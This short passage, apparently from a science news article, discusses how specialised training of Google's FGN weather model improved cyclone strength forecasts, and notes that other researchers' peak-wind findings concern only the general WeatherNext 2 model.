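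More specialised training may reduce the error. Alet and colleagues report that an experimental version of FGN, trained to predict cyclones directly, forecast their strength substantially better in internal tests. Google now offers specialised cyclone models alongside the general version of WeatherNext 2. Chalumeau and colleagues' peak-wind results apply only to the general model.
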